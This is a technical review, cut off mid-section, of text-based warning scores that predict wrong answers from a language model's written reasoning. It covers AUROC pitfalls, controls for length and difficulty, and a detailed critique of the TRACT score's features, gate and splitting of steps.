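# Signs of unreliable reasoning in a language model's written steps: wandering, hedging, uneven steps and disagreement between samples

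## What a reasoning trace is and how a warning score is judged

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out some working before they answer, because a user prompts them to or because their developers trained them to. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. A trace may be four lines long for a school arithmetic problem, but it can run to thousands of tokens for a competition problem, with false starts, checks and changes of method.

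Traces that end in wrong answers tend to be longer, more hesitant and less regular than those that end in right ones. A warning score measures features like these, and a higher score means more reason to distrust the answer.

Most of these scores require splitting the trace into steps, but traces have no natural boundaries between steps. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at blank lines. If a model wrote one solid block, it splits at list items instead, or failing that, at single line breaks. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences and measures the share that contain a hedge such as "perhaps". A step in one study can therefore contain several steps of another, so per-step figures from different studies can't be compared directly.

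A model also picks its tokens with some randomness, so asking it the same question ten times yields ten different traces, called samples, and sometimes several different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Zollicoffer and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.3, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight at 0.6. Higher temperatures generally give more varied samples, so how much the samples disagree depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose.

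### Three levels of access

The simplest warning sign would be the model's own stated confidence, but this can be badly wrong on hard questions. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet report their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Both models were right about 9% of the time, and their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 78 and 85 percentage points on average.

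The alternatives differ in how much of the model they need to see:

- Text access means the written traces and answers and nothing else.
- Probability access adds the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), for instance, follows a model's uncertainty along the trace and uses the shape of that curve to predict whether the final answer is correct.
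- Activation access adds the internal numbers that the model computes for each token. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from them, and for this they normally need the model's weights.

Users of commercial models often have only the text. According to *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a score based on hedging and self-checking, proprietary reasoning services don't expose the model's raw output scores or the probabilities of its reasoning tokens. The rest of this report focuses on text-only scores and includes studies with access to more than the text where they supply a control that the text-only studies lack.

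Scores that use only the text can still require a lot of computation. Some need a single trace, others need ten, and some need a second language model to judge whether two passages mean the same thing.

### What counts as a wrong answer

To test a score, researchers need to know which traces were bad. Nearly all of them judge a trace by whether its final answer is correct. Althoubi's grader, for example, compares numbers on mathematics problems and option letters on multiple-choice ones. Researchers in this area often call a wrong final answer a hallucination, though elsewhere the word usually means an invented fact.

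Under this convention, nobody checks the steps. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most mathematics benchmarks compare only final answers, so a solution with a skipped argument, a misapplied theorem or two errors that cancel out still passes if its final answer is right. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of striking out the 6 in the numerator and denominator of 16/64, which leaves the correct value, 1/4.

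Mang and colleagues also tested whether stronger models do this. They collected 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through unsound reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through unsound reasoning. These rates don't represent ordinary use, since the questions were hand-picked. But if a warning score is judged by whether the final answer is right, it would sometimes be counted as wrong for correctly flagging unsound reasoning.

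Four benchmarks recur in the studies:

- MATH-500 has 500 competition-style mathematics problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with free-form answers.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers kept only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.
- BIG-Bench Hard has 23 varied reasoning tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. In one of them, the model must work out who holds which object after a series of swaps.
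- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with up to ten options per question.

### AUROC and false alarms

The usual measure of a warning score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher warning score, counting ties as half.

Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and four right answers score 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 12 pairs. The 0.9 beats all four right answers, the 0.7 beats three and the 0.3 beats two. Nine pairs out of 12 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score works backwards. (Some papers score confidence instead of suspicion, or multiply by 100. Neither changes the substance.)

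AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) prefer it because a count of words or tokens is not a probability and has no natural scale. They contrast it with calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time can bring that gap to zero by stating 70% confidence on every question, but this doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, also uses AUROC as its primary measure.

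On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit the AUROC a score can reach, because the trace behind a lucky guess may look the same as the trace behind an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates this limit for a model that knows some answers and guesses uniformly on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$ and the chance rate is $c$, the share it knows is $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond, where chance is 25%, which gives $K\approx0.18$ and implies that 53% of its right answers were lucky. Even a score that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would then reach an AUROC of only 0.735, so an observed AUROC of about 0.6 on such a benchmark is closer to the best possible result than it seems.

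AUROC also takes no account of how common wrong answers are, and a user who acts on the warnings cares about that a great deal. Take an invented score and a threshold at which it flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. (If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.) For 1,000 answers the results are:

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
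|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 200 | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 50 | 35 | 285 | 11% |

In the last row, the user gets about eight false alarms for every real error. A stricter threshold helps only somewhat. With the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only 5% of right answers catches about 28% of wrong ones, which gives 14 real errors and 48 false alarms. An error rate of 5% is plausible, since the four reasoning models in Althoubi's study got roughly 95% of MATH-500 right.

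*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) shows the same effect in real data. Its detectors use a model's activations to find the token where a hallucination begins, and only 2.4% of tokens in the main dataset are such starting points. Two detectors reached AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.895, but their areas under the precision-recall curve were only 0.330 and 0.362. This area is roughly the share of flags that are justified, averaged over all thresholds. Guessing would give 0.024, so both detectors do far better than chance, but much worse than an AUROC of 0.9 suggests.

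### Two jobs for one score

Warning scores have two uses. One is to flag questions the model will probably get wrong, so that a person can check them or a stronger model can take over. The other is to choose among several traces for the same question. A score can be good at the first and useless for the second, and the usual AUROC, computed over all traces pooled, does not measure the two abilities separately.

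*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two questions and ten traces for each. Restated in terms of warnings, the example has a model that gets the easy question right nine times and the hard question right once. A score gives 0 to every trace for the easy question and 1 to every trace for the hard one. Its AUROC is 0.9 when all 20 traces are pooled, but 0.5 within either question, because every pair there is tied. The score reflects only the questions' difficulty, so using it to choose among traces for the same question is no better than choosing at random.

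Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general rule. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which both traces answer the same question. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In the two-question example, 18 of the 100 pairs consist of two traces from the same question, so $\lambda=0.18$. This fraction shrinks quickly as questions are added. For 100 questions with five right and five wrong traces each, it is 1%, so the pooled figure comes almost entirely from comparing traces from different questions. With one trace per question, a common design, $\lambda$ is zero.

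Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Bulut tested a predictor that uses neither the trace nor the question, and rates an attempt by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. It reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 traces from DeepSeek-R1, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On GPQA-Diamond questions answered by a Llama model, it reached 0.917. Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from activations at the fourth token of a trace. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but when attempts were compared only with others at the same problem, it scored 0.496, which is chance. That comparison used the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts.

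Those results concern activations, and text might contain information about an attempt that is not available to an early probe. But the same arithmetic applies to any score, so a pooled AUROC of 0.85 from text alone is not evidence that the score measures anything about the reasoning.

In practice, too, a score can do one of the two jobs well and the other badly. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of getting a confidence value from nine models and used the values to weight a vote among samples. The best-calibrated method, a plain yes-or-no self-rating, needed only 10% fewer samples than an unweighted vote to reach the same accuracy, the smallest reduction of the four. It ranked the right answer above a wrong one for the same question only 52% of the time. The probability that the model attached to "yes, this is correct"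 was less well calibrated, but it ranked 62% of such pairs correctly and reduced the number of samples needed by 46%.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap for scores built from token probabilities. They tested four such scores on five models, and in every combination the score separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right traces from wrong ones for the same question.

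A score that detects difficulty is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check. But if the score is tracking difficulty, that weakens the claim that it has found a flaw in the reasoning.

### Controls for length and difficulty

Trace length is the other simple explanation that a new score has to outperform. On the four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, though the lengths of the two groups overlapped heavily. Counts of anything that accumulates over a trace, such as hedges, question marks or abandoned attempts, will therefore tend to be higher in wrong traces, even if the feature is not itself a sign of error.

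A warning score can therefore be compared with a length-only baseline, which is just the number of words or tokens. Devic and colleagues propose this as a standard comparison because it is trivial to compute and needs no change to the prompt. Althoubi argues that a signal which does not beat length "has not been shown to measure anything length does not". A stricter version fits a line that predicts the feature from length, then tests only the part that length doesn't predict. Dividing by length may not be enough, because earlier work that Althoubi cites found that scores normalised for length can still depend on it.

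Length can also predict errors because of how responses are cut off and graded. A trace that hits the token limit before it reaches an answer is as long as the limit allows, and it will normally count as wrong. The limits range from 2,048 tokens in Zollicoffer and colleagues' study to 32,768 in Althoubi's. Answers that a grader cannot parse also count as wrong, and Althoubi found that these came disproportionately from long responses.

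The cleanest control for difficulty is the within-question comparison, which sets right traces against wrong ones for the same question. This excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the result applies only to the questions in between. Bulut began with 128 problems and could use 22. Two traces for the same question can still differ in length, so a convincing test would control for both difficulty and length.

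When a study has only one trace per question, researchers have two weaker options. They can check whether the score adds anything to a prediction based only on the question's topic, rated difficulty and wording, as Bulut did in a separate experiment. Or they can sort questions by difficulty and compute the AUROC within each level. Devic and colleagues did this with levels that GPT-4o assigned, and they acknowledge that other measures of difficulty might track trace length more closely. Even within a level, one question can be much harder than another for a particular model.

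TRACT, the score that Zollicoffer and colleagues propose, compares samples by combining features of all ten traces for a question into one number. Because the traces share that number, TRACT cannot choose among them, and a within-question comparison would give 0.5 however informative the features were. To check whether a score of this kind measures more than the question's difficulty, it has to be compared with a baseline built from the question.

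## A score built from the wording of ten sampled traces

Zollicoffer and colleagues published TRACT (Trace Rhetorical and Coherence Trajectory) in May 2026. They start from the idea that the steps of a correct trace tend to become more direct, its vocabulary tends to stabilise, and other samples tend to become more like it. They expect an incorrect trace to wander, with the model restarting, hedging, writing questions to itself and writing at length where it should be brief.

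TRACT turns this idea into eleven counts of words, punctuation marks and steps. None of them checks whether a step follows from the one before, and the paper states that TRACT "is not a proof checker". The meaning of the score therefore depends on the exact formulas, and some of these measure something other than what they were intended to measure.

### From ten traces to a list of steps

The model answers each question ten times, following a prompt to solve the problem step by step, show its reasoning at each step, and put the answer on the last line after "Final Answer:". It samples each token from only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, and it must stop after 2,048 tokens even if it hasn't finished.

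TRACT then splits each trace at blank lines, with the fallbacks described earlier for solid blocks of text. It discards fragments of fewer than five characters and steps that consist only of punctuation or formatting. It also deletes steps that announce the answer, such as those containing "Final Answer:" or "The answer is", so that the score depends on the reasoning and not on the answer. (REMOVE, one of the paper's two tests for detectors that rely on the answer, deletes the same kind of line, so TRACT's score should barely change under it by construction.)

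This deletion is rough. It looks for set phrases, so it can miss an answer worded differently, such as "so the total is 12 apples", which contains neither of the phrases above. It also removes whole steps, so it presumably deletes all of a paragraph that has three lines of algebra followed by "The answer is 12".

CausalT5K, one of the paper's four benchmarks, contains more than 5,000 claims about cause and effect and uses a different prompt. The prompt lays out five steps in advance, then asks for the final answer, then for an explanation. The last step left after the deletion will often be part of that explanation, which the model wrote after giving its answer.

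### The eleven features

For a trace with $T$ steps, let $w_i$ be the number of words in step $i$, $q_i$ the number of question marks and $h_i$ the number of hedges. Let $U_i$ be the set of distinct words in the step, converted to lower case, and $E_i$ the set of its capitalised words, excluding function words that open a sentence and words that belong to the answer format. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The Jaccard similarity $J$ of two sets of words is the number of words in both divided by the number in either. A plus sign means a larger value raises the warning.

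| Block | Feature | Value for one trace or one pair | Over the ten traces | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | QuestionRate | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i q_i$ | mean | + |
| Coherence | WordsPerStep | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i w_i$ | mean | + |
| Coherence | PlateauFrac | $\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\mathbf{1}[w_i\le w_{i-1}]$ | mean | + |
| Structure | HedgeSlope | slope of $h_i$ against $i/T$ | mean | + |
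| Structure | ColonFrac | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{step } i \text{ has a colon}]$ | mean | − |
| Structure | MaxStepWc | $\max_i w_i$ | mean | − |
| Structure | ScMax | $T$ | maximum | + |
| Structure | WcVarSlope | slope of $\mathrm{Var}(w_{i-2},w_{i-1},w_i)$ against $i/T$, from $i=3$ | mean | + |
| Content | MidUnigramDiv | $1-J$ for the sets $U_i$ at step $\lfloor T/2\rfloor$ of each trace | mean over 45 pairs | + |
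| Content | FinalUnigramDiv | $1-J$ for the sets $U_i$ at the last step of each trace | mean over 45 pairs | + |
| Content | EntityRepeat | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\mathbf{1}[E_i\cap E_{i-1}\neq\varnothing]$ | mean | + |

(The paper prints PlateauFrac's denominator as $T_{k-1}$, the number of steps in the previous trace. This is presumably a misprint for $T_k-1$, which the table uses.)

The slopes are ordinary least-squares slopes. With $x_i=i/T$ and $y_i$ the quantity in question,

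$$\text{slope}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

Dividing the position by $T$ puts short and long traces on the same scale, so a slope is roughly the change from the start of a trace to its end.

The coherence block measures how each trace is written. Questions the model asks itself and wordy steps count as signs of trouble, because a model that can work out the next step states its claims and moves on. PlateauFrac is the share of steps that are no longer than the one before, which counts as a sign that the reasoning has stalled.

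The structure block mostly tracks how a trace changes from start to finish. HedgeSlope is positive when hedges accumulate towards the end. WcVarSlope compares the lengths of three steps at a time and is positive when they become more uneven as the trace goes on. ScMax is meant to detect when one of the ten traces has far more steps than the rest. Two features lower the warning: colons, because they often introduce cases or lists, and the length of the longest step, because the authors think a long step may contain concentrated reasoning.

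The two divergence features in the content block compare the wording of different samples midway and at the end, based on the assumption that sound attempts pass through the same concepts and reach the same conclusion. EntityRepeat detects names that recur in the next step, as a sign that the reasoning is repeating itself without making progress.

### Scaling, weights and the gate

The eleven values have very different units, so TRACT rescales each of them. It subtracts the median, divides by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and cuts off anything below −3 or above 3. Within a block, all features have weights of the same size, with the signs in the table. Writing $S$, $C$ and $N$ for the weighted sums of the structure, coherence and content blocks, the score is

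$$\text{TRACT}=S+(1-\alpha)(C+N),\qquad \alpha=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\bar w-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\bar w$ is the value of WordsPerStep before rescaling, with $\mu=28$ and $\sigma^2=50$. The factor $1-\alpha$ is a gate that scales down the coherence and content blocks. It is meant to switch off the style-dependent features for long explanatory prose. This is reasonable, because a question mark in a terse list of steps may mean that the model is confused, but in a long explanatory paragraph it may just introduce the next point.

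The score for one question depends on the other questions, because the rescaling uses a median and an interquartile range computed over a set of questions. The paper doesn't state which set it used, though all the questions for one model on one benchmark would be the natural choice. Someone with a single question and ten traces can't compute TRACT without such a set. If a model's traces contain no questions on more than three quarters of the problems, the interquartile range of QuestionRate is 0, and the paper doesn't explain how to handle the resulting division by zero.

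### A worked example

Two invented traces of four steps each are enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A, words | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Trace A, hedges | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace B, words | 8 | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| Trace B, hedges | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In trace A, the model hedges early and then stops hedging. In trace B, it starts confidently, begins to hedge in the third step, and finishes with a long step.

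The positions $i/T$ are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their mean is 0.625, and their squared deviations from it sum to 0.3125. For trace A, the numerator of the slope formula is $-0.375-0.125=-0.5$, so the hedge slope is $-0.5/0.3125=-1.6$. For trace B, the slope is $(0.125\times1+0.375\times2)/0.3125=2.8$. HedgeSlope is the average of the two slopes, 0.6.

WcVarSlope uses two windows of three steps in each trace. In trace A, the windows (8, 9, 8) and (9, 8, 9) have the same variance, so the slope is 0. In trace B, the variance rises from 0.67 for (8, 10, 9) to 93.6 for (10, 9, 30). The two windows are 0.25 apart on the position scale, so the slope is about 372. The average over the two traces is 186. These variances divide the sum of squared deviations by three. The paper doesn't state which definition of variance it uses, and dividing by two would give a slope of about 557 for trace B.

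The next table continues the example with made-up medians and interquartile ranges. It also assumes that neither trace contains a colon and that every weight is 1.

| Feature | Value | Median | Interquartile range | Rescaled | Effect on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeSlope | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| ColonFrac | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| MaxStepWc | 19.5 | 30 | 15 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
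| ScMax | 4 | 6 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| WcVarSlope | 186 | 20 | 40 | 3 (cut from 4.1) | +3.0 |

The structure block comes to 5.2, mostly because of one 30-word step at the end of one trace. If that step had 9 words and the same two hedges, the block would be 2.3. The long step also affects MaxStepWc, where it lowers the warning, so TRACT counts the same step as both irregularity and concentrated reasoning.

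Trace A averages 8.5 words per step and trace B 14.25, so $\bar w\approx11.4$. The gate is then $\alpha=\exp(-16.6^2/100)\approx0.06$, so the other two blocks count at 94% of their full weight.

One of the features in those blocks, FinalUnigramDiv, compares the words of the last steps. Suppose two traces end with "so the total is 12 apples" and "so the total is 15 apples". They share five of their seven distinct words, so their Jaccard distance is $1-5/7\approx0.29$, although at least one of the answers must be wrong. If the second trace had ended with "hence there are 12 apples altogether", the two would agree on the answer but share only two of ten distinct words, for a distance of 0.8. The feature would therefore give a much stronger warning for two phrasings of the same answer than for two different answers.

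### Where the formulas depart from the ideas

The table in the paper describes HedgeSlope as an increase in "hedge density", but the formula uses the number of hedges in each step without adjusting for the step's length. If a model hedges at a constant rate per word and its steps get longer, HedgeSlope goes up. Trace B has one hedge in nine words in its third step and two in thirty words in its fourth, so its hedge count doubles while its hedge density falls by 40%.

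The word list also includes "however" and "although", which mark contrast rather than doubt. A model may well write "however, 1 is not prime" in a sound argument. Of the eight words the paper names from its list, only four ("perhaps", "might", "could" and "seems") are also on the list that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used, which omits even "maybe". A hedging result obtained with one list may not hold for the other.

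PlateauFrac seems to have the wrong sign, at least by the paper's own reasoning. The paper says that a faulty trace "expands when it should compress", and it gives failure to compress as a reason why wordy steps count against a trace. Yet a trace whose steps shrink steadily from 30 words to 20, 12 and 6 gets a PlateauFrac of 1, the worst possible value, and the same lengths in reverse order get 0. WcVarSlope ranks the two traces the other way, at about −85 for the shrinking trace and +85 for the growing one, so it's hard to say what the two features measure together.

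ScMax is the number of steps in the longest trace. It is meant to detect disagreement about how many steps a problem needs, but it doesn't measure how much the step counts differ. If nine traces have four steps and the tenth has 12, ScMax is 12, yet it rises to 30 if all ten traces agree on 30 steps. A measure of disagreement would subtract something like the median step count from the maximum.

The divergence features have a similar problem with length. In the worked example, trace A ends with a 9-word step and trace B with a 30-word step. Even if B's last step contained every word of A's, the distance between them would be at least 0.7, provided no word repeats within a step. At the midpoint, TRACT compares the second step of a four-step trace with the sixth step of a twelve-step one. These steps could be at the same stage of the argument, but they won't be if one run spelled out its setup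 at greater length.

EntityRepeat fails most clearly on the BIG-Bench Hard task in which people swap objects. A careful solution restates who holds what after every swap, so every step repeats the names in the step before and the feature takes its maximum value. That maximum also depends on the length of the trace, because the feature divides a sum of $T-1$ terms by $T$. It is 0.75 for a four-step trace and 0.95 for a twenty-step one.

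### What the cited studies support

For three of these ideas, Zollicoffer and colleagues cite earlier work on slightly different subjects. For EntityRepeat, they cite *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which examines loops in which a model's own text becomes the premise for writing the same thing again. That paper separates loops of numbers from loops of statements, and a loop of numbers may contain no capitalised words. Duan and colleagues also found that the model repeats itself in meaning before it repeats itself in wording, and a count of shared words would tend to miss that earlier repetition.

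The source for WcVarSlope is *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, by Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024). Despite the title, they varied the number of steps, not how even the step lengths were. Adding steps to the worked examples in a prompt, or just telling the model that it must think more steps, usually raised accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the instruction alone raised it from 64% to 76%. If anything, this counts against the plus sign on ScMax. But the two don't strictly conflict, since a model told to write more steps is in a different position from one that writes more because the question is hard for it.

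TRACT cites Vanhoyweghen and colleagues to support the claim that changes along a trace matter. They did measure a kind of change, by having a second model rate the most positive and most negative emotional tone in each trace and identify the order in which the two occurred. For hedging, though, they used the overall share of hedged sentences, not its slope. HedgeSlope and the other features may still be sound, but the evidence for them has to come from TRACT's own results.

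### Step boundaries and the gate

All eleven features depend on how the response is split into steps, and seven of them are averages, maxima or slopes of per-step quantities. The paper's main text describes a step as the smallest unit of reasoning visible in the response, such as a numbered line or a single inference. But the procedure in its appendix splits at blank lines, so one step can contain several inferences.

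Traces are commonly split into steps at blank lines, which is better than splitting them at arbitrary points. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) took 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces and had three language models judge whether the text changed direction there. They found a change at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1% of points inside a step. Blank lines therefore do pick up real changes of direction, but about two thirds or more of them fall where the reasoning continues. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that the method is less robust when a model uses single line breaks. That paper splits at a blank line only where a sentence has ended, which works better for code and long algebraic derivations.

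One rule for splitting a trace into steps can give several times as many steps as another. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which follows a model's uncertainty along its trace, asked models to put each step on its own line but split the traces at blank lines. The median trace from a Mistral model had 2 steps when split at blank lines and would have had 8 if split at every line break. For another model, the medians were 7 and 25. The paper calls this mismatch a defect in its protocol.

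TRACT's fallback covers only some of these cases because, as the paper describes it, it applies when a trace has no paragraph breaks. If a model writes twenty numbered lines and then leaves one blank line before "Final Answer", the trace has a paragraph break, so the twenty lines would count as a single step. WcVarSlope can't be computed for such a trace, since two windows of three steps require at least four steps. The paper doesn't mention how TRACT treats traces with too few steps.

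The gate makes this worse, because it depends on the average number of words per step:

| Mean words per step | Weight on the coherence and content blocks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 28 | 0 |
| 36 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

A 224-word trace with the Mistral medians averages 28 words per step if it is split into 8 steps, and the gate removes both blocks. Splitting the same text into 2 steps raises the average to 112, and both blocks count in full even though the reasoning hasn't changed. A smaller change to the splitting rule also matters. When *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split 100 traces into sentences instead of paragraphs, the average number of units rose from 111.7 to 182.3. At that ratio, a trace with 28 words per paragraph has about 17 per sentence, which would raise the weight from 0 to 0.69.

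The table also shows a more basic problem with the gate. It is meant to suppress two blocks for prose-heavy traces, but it is a bell curve centred on 28 words per step, so it suppresses them at 28 and leaves them almost untouched at 50, though a 50-word step is surely more like a prose paragraph. A curve that rose with the number of words and stayed high would match the stated purpose. The bell curve would do little harm if hardly any traces averaged much more than 28 words per step, but the paper doesn't give the distribution.

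Scores are also hard to compare between questions on different sides of the gate. If each weight is 1, a question at 28 words per step uses only the five structure features and can score between −15 and 15, while a question far from 28 uses all eleven features and can score between −33 and 33. The AUROC calculation then ranks both kinds of question in a single list.

### Temperature and the token limit

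At a temperature of 0.3, ten samples may differ very little, which is a problem for features that measure differences between them. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) tested how temperature affects a score based on whether sampled answers mean the same thing. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the score's AUROC was highest at 0.5. Lower temperatures made the answers more accurate but less varied, and higher ones did the opposite. For models that answer questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found the best results at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0, with clear gains from adding samples up to about 15.

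Both studies measured disagreement between answers, not between the words of intermediate steps, where even slight randomness produces some variation. The best temperature for TRACT may therefore differ, but Zollicoffer and colleagues report results for only one temperature.

TRACT's limit of 2,048 tokens probably matters more. One of its five models is gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b used an average of more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. MATH-500 is easier and should need far fewer. Still, another of the five models belongs to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano family. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) switched off the thinking mode of Nemotron models because 41.9% of samples hit a limit of 16,000 tokens, about eight times TRACT's.

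Truncated traces, which normally count as wrong, also differ from finished ones in the text that TRACT scores, for a reason that has little to do with hesitation. Finished traces have their answer line removed, whereas truncated traces have no answer line and their last step may stop in the middle of a calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* had a similar asymmetry. In a sample of 100 traces, its final measurement left out the step with the answer in 65 of the 67 complete traces and in none of the 33 truncated ones, so the two groups' final measurements were not comparable.

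Althoubi recommends that studies report the token limit and, for each dataset, the share of truncated responses. Zollicoffer and colleagues give the limit but not the share. They also don't state whether thinking modes were on. The gpt-oss models add more uncertainty because they have three levels of reasoning effort and write their reasoning and their answer to the user in separate channels. The paper doesn't make clear which text it scored, and text from the answer channel would be a tidy explanation written after the reasoning was over.

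### Choices without a reported basis

The paper gives an intuition for the sign of each of the eleven features but doesn't explain how its authors chose the signs or the gate's values of 28 and 50. If they fixed everything in advance, or on separate data, the benchmark results are a fair test. If they adjusted the signs or the gate after seeing which traces were wrong, the results will be somewhat too good. Eleven features allow 2,048 combinations of signs, which gives many chances to find one that does well by luck.

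A signal's sign can depend on how a model is run, so intuition is not always a safe guide to it. Althoubi fitted a combination of six confidence signals to each of several models. For Qwen3-8B, the probability of the answer tokens got a positive weight with reasoning switched off and a negative one with reasoning switched on, although the model's parameters were identical. TRACT doesn't use that signal, but it does use the same signs for all five models. To guard against choosing signs after the fact, Althoubi declared the direction of each individual signal once, in a specification table, and wrote down sixteen numerical predictions before running the analyses that tested them; five of the predictions failed.

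Fixed, equal weights have the advantage of leaving fewer numbers to tune, and Althoubi's fitted combination gained nothing over its best single signal on benchmarks other than the one it was fitted on. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested TRACT with whole blocks left out, which gives some idea of what each block contributes. They didn't report tests with other signs, other gate values or no gate. They also didn't state whether the weights are equal across blocks as well as within them, which matters because structure has five features and the other blocks have three each.

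TRACT produces one number per question, so each question needs a single label even when its ten traces reach different answers. The paper bases performance on "the initial response", which could mean the first of the ten samples or the responses before any alteration. A version that scores single traces, which the paper doesn't include, would avoid this ambiguity and could also be used to choose between traces. It would be easy to build because only the two divergence features need a second trace, and ScMax for a single trace is its step count.

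Giving one score per question also means that a benchmark of 198 questions yields only 198 scores, however many traces are sampled. The paper gives no confidence intervals. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 from 99 wrong and 99 right answers has a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.82. With 25 wrong answers out of 500, the interval for the same AUROC would be about 0.64 to 0.86. Differences of a few points between TRACT and another detector could easily be noise.

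The most serious omission is a length-only baseline. Five of the eleven features (WordsPerStep, PlateauFrac, MaxStepWc, ScMax and WcVarSlope) use only the number of steps and the number of words in each. Multiplying a trace's step count by its words per step gives its total length, and TRACT raises the warning when either is higher. Althoubi found that length alone reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.93 across eight models on MATH-500, one of TRACT's benchmarks. Length may well be a weaker signal in TRACT's traces, because the tighter token limit leaves it much less room to vary. Zollicoffer and colleagues could check this without new samples by averaging the word counts of each question's ten traces and computing the AUROC of that average.

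## Observational studies of length, abandoned attempts and drift

A length-only baseline matters for TRACT because length is often a strong warning sign in its own right.

Devic and colleagues tested length on ten datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions on medicine, science and general knowledge. They compared a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with four reasoning models further trained from models in the same family. Length had an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.63 for the general-purpose model, depending on the prompt, and 0.65 to 0.76 for the reasoning models. Results varied widely between datasets. For the reasoning models, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.85 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 to 0.64 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many disciplines.

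The prompts also asked each model how confident it was, and this stated confidence carried partly different information from length. When Devic and colleagues put the two on the same scale and added them, the sum outperformed either one alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

Length seems to measure more than difficulty. In a comparison of answers to 10,000 mathematics problems within levels of rated difficulty, length predicted whether an answer was correct better than chance at every level, including the hardest. It tended to work less well on hard problems that the model often got wrong.

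### Does reasoning training cause the signal?

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes how length relates to accuracy. One possible cause is a quirk of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average. The original version divides each response's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer is therefore penalized less per token than a short one, which could teach a model to ramble when it is failing.

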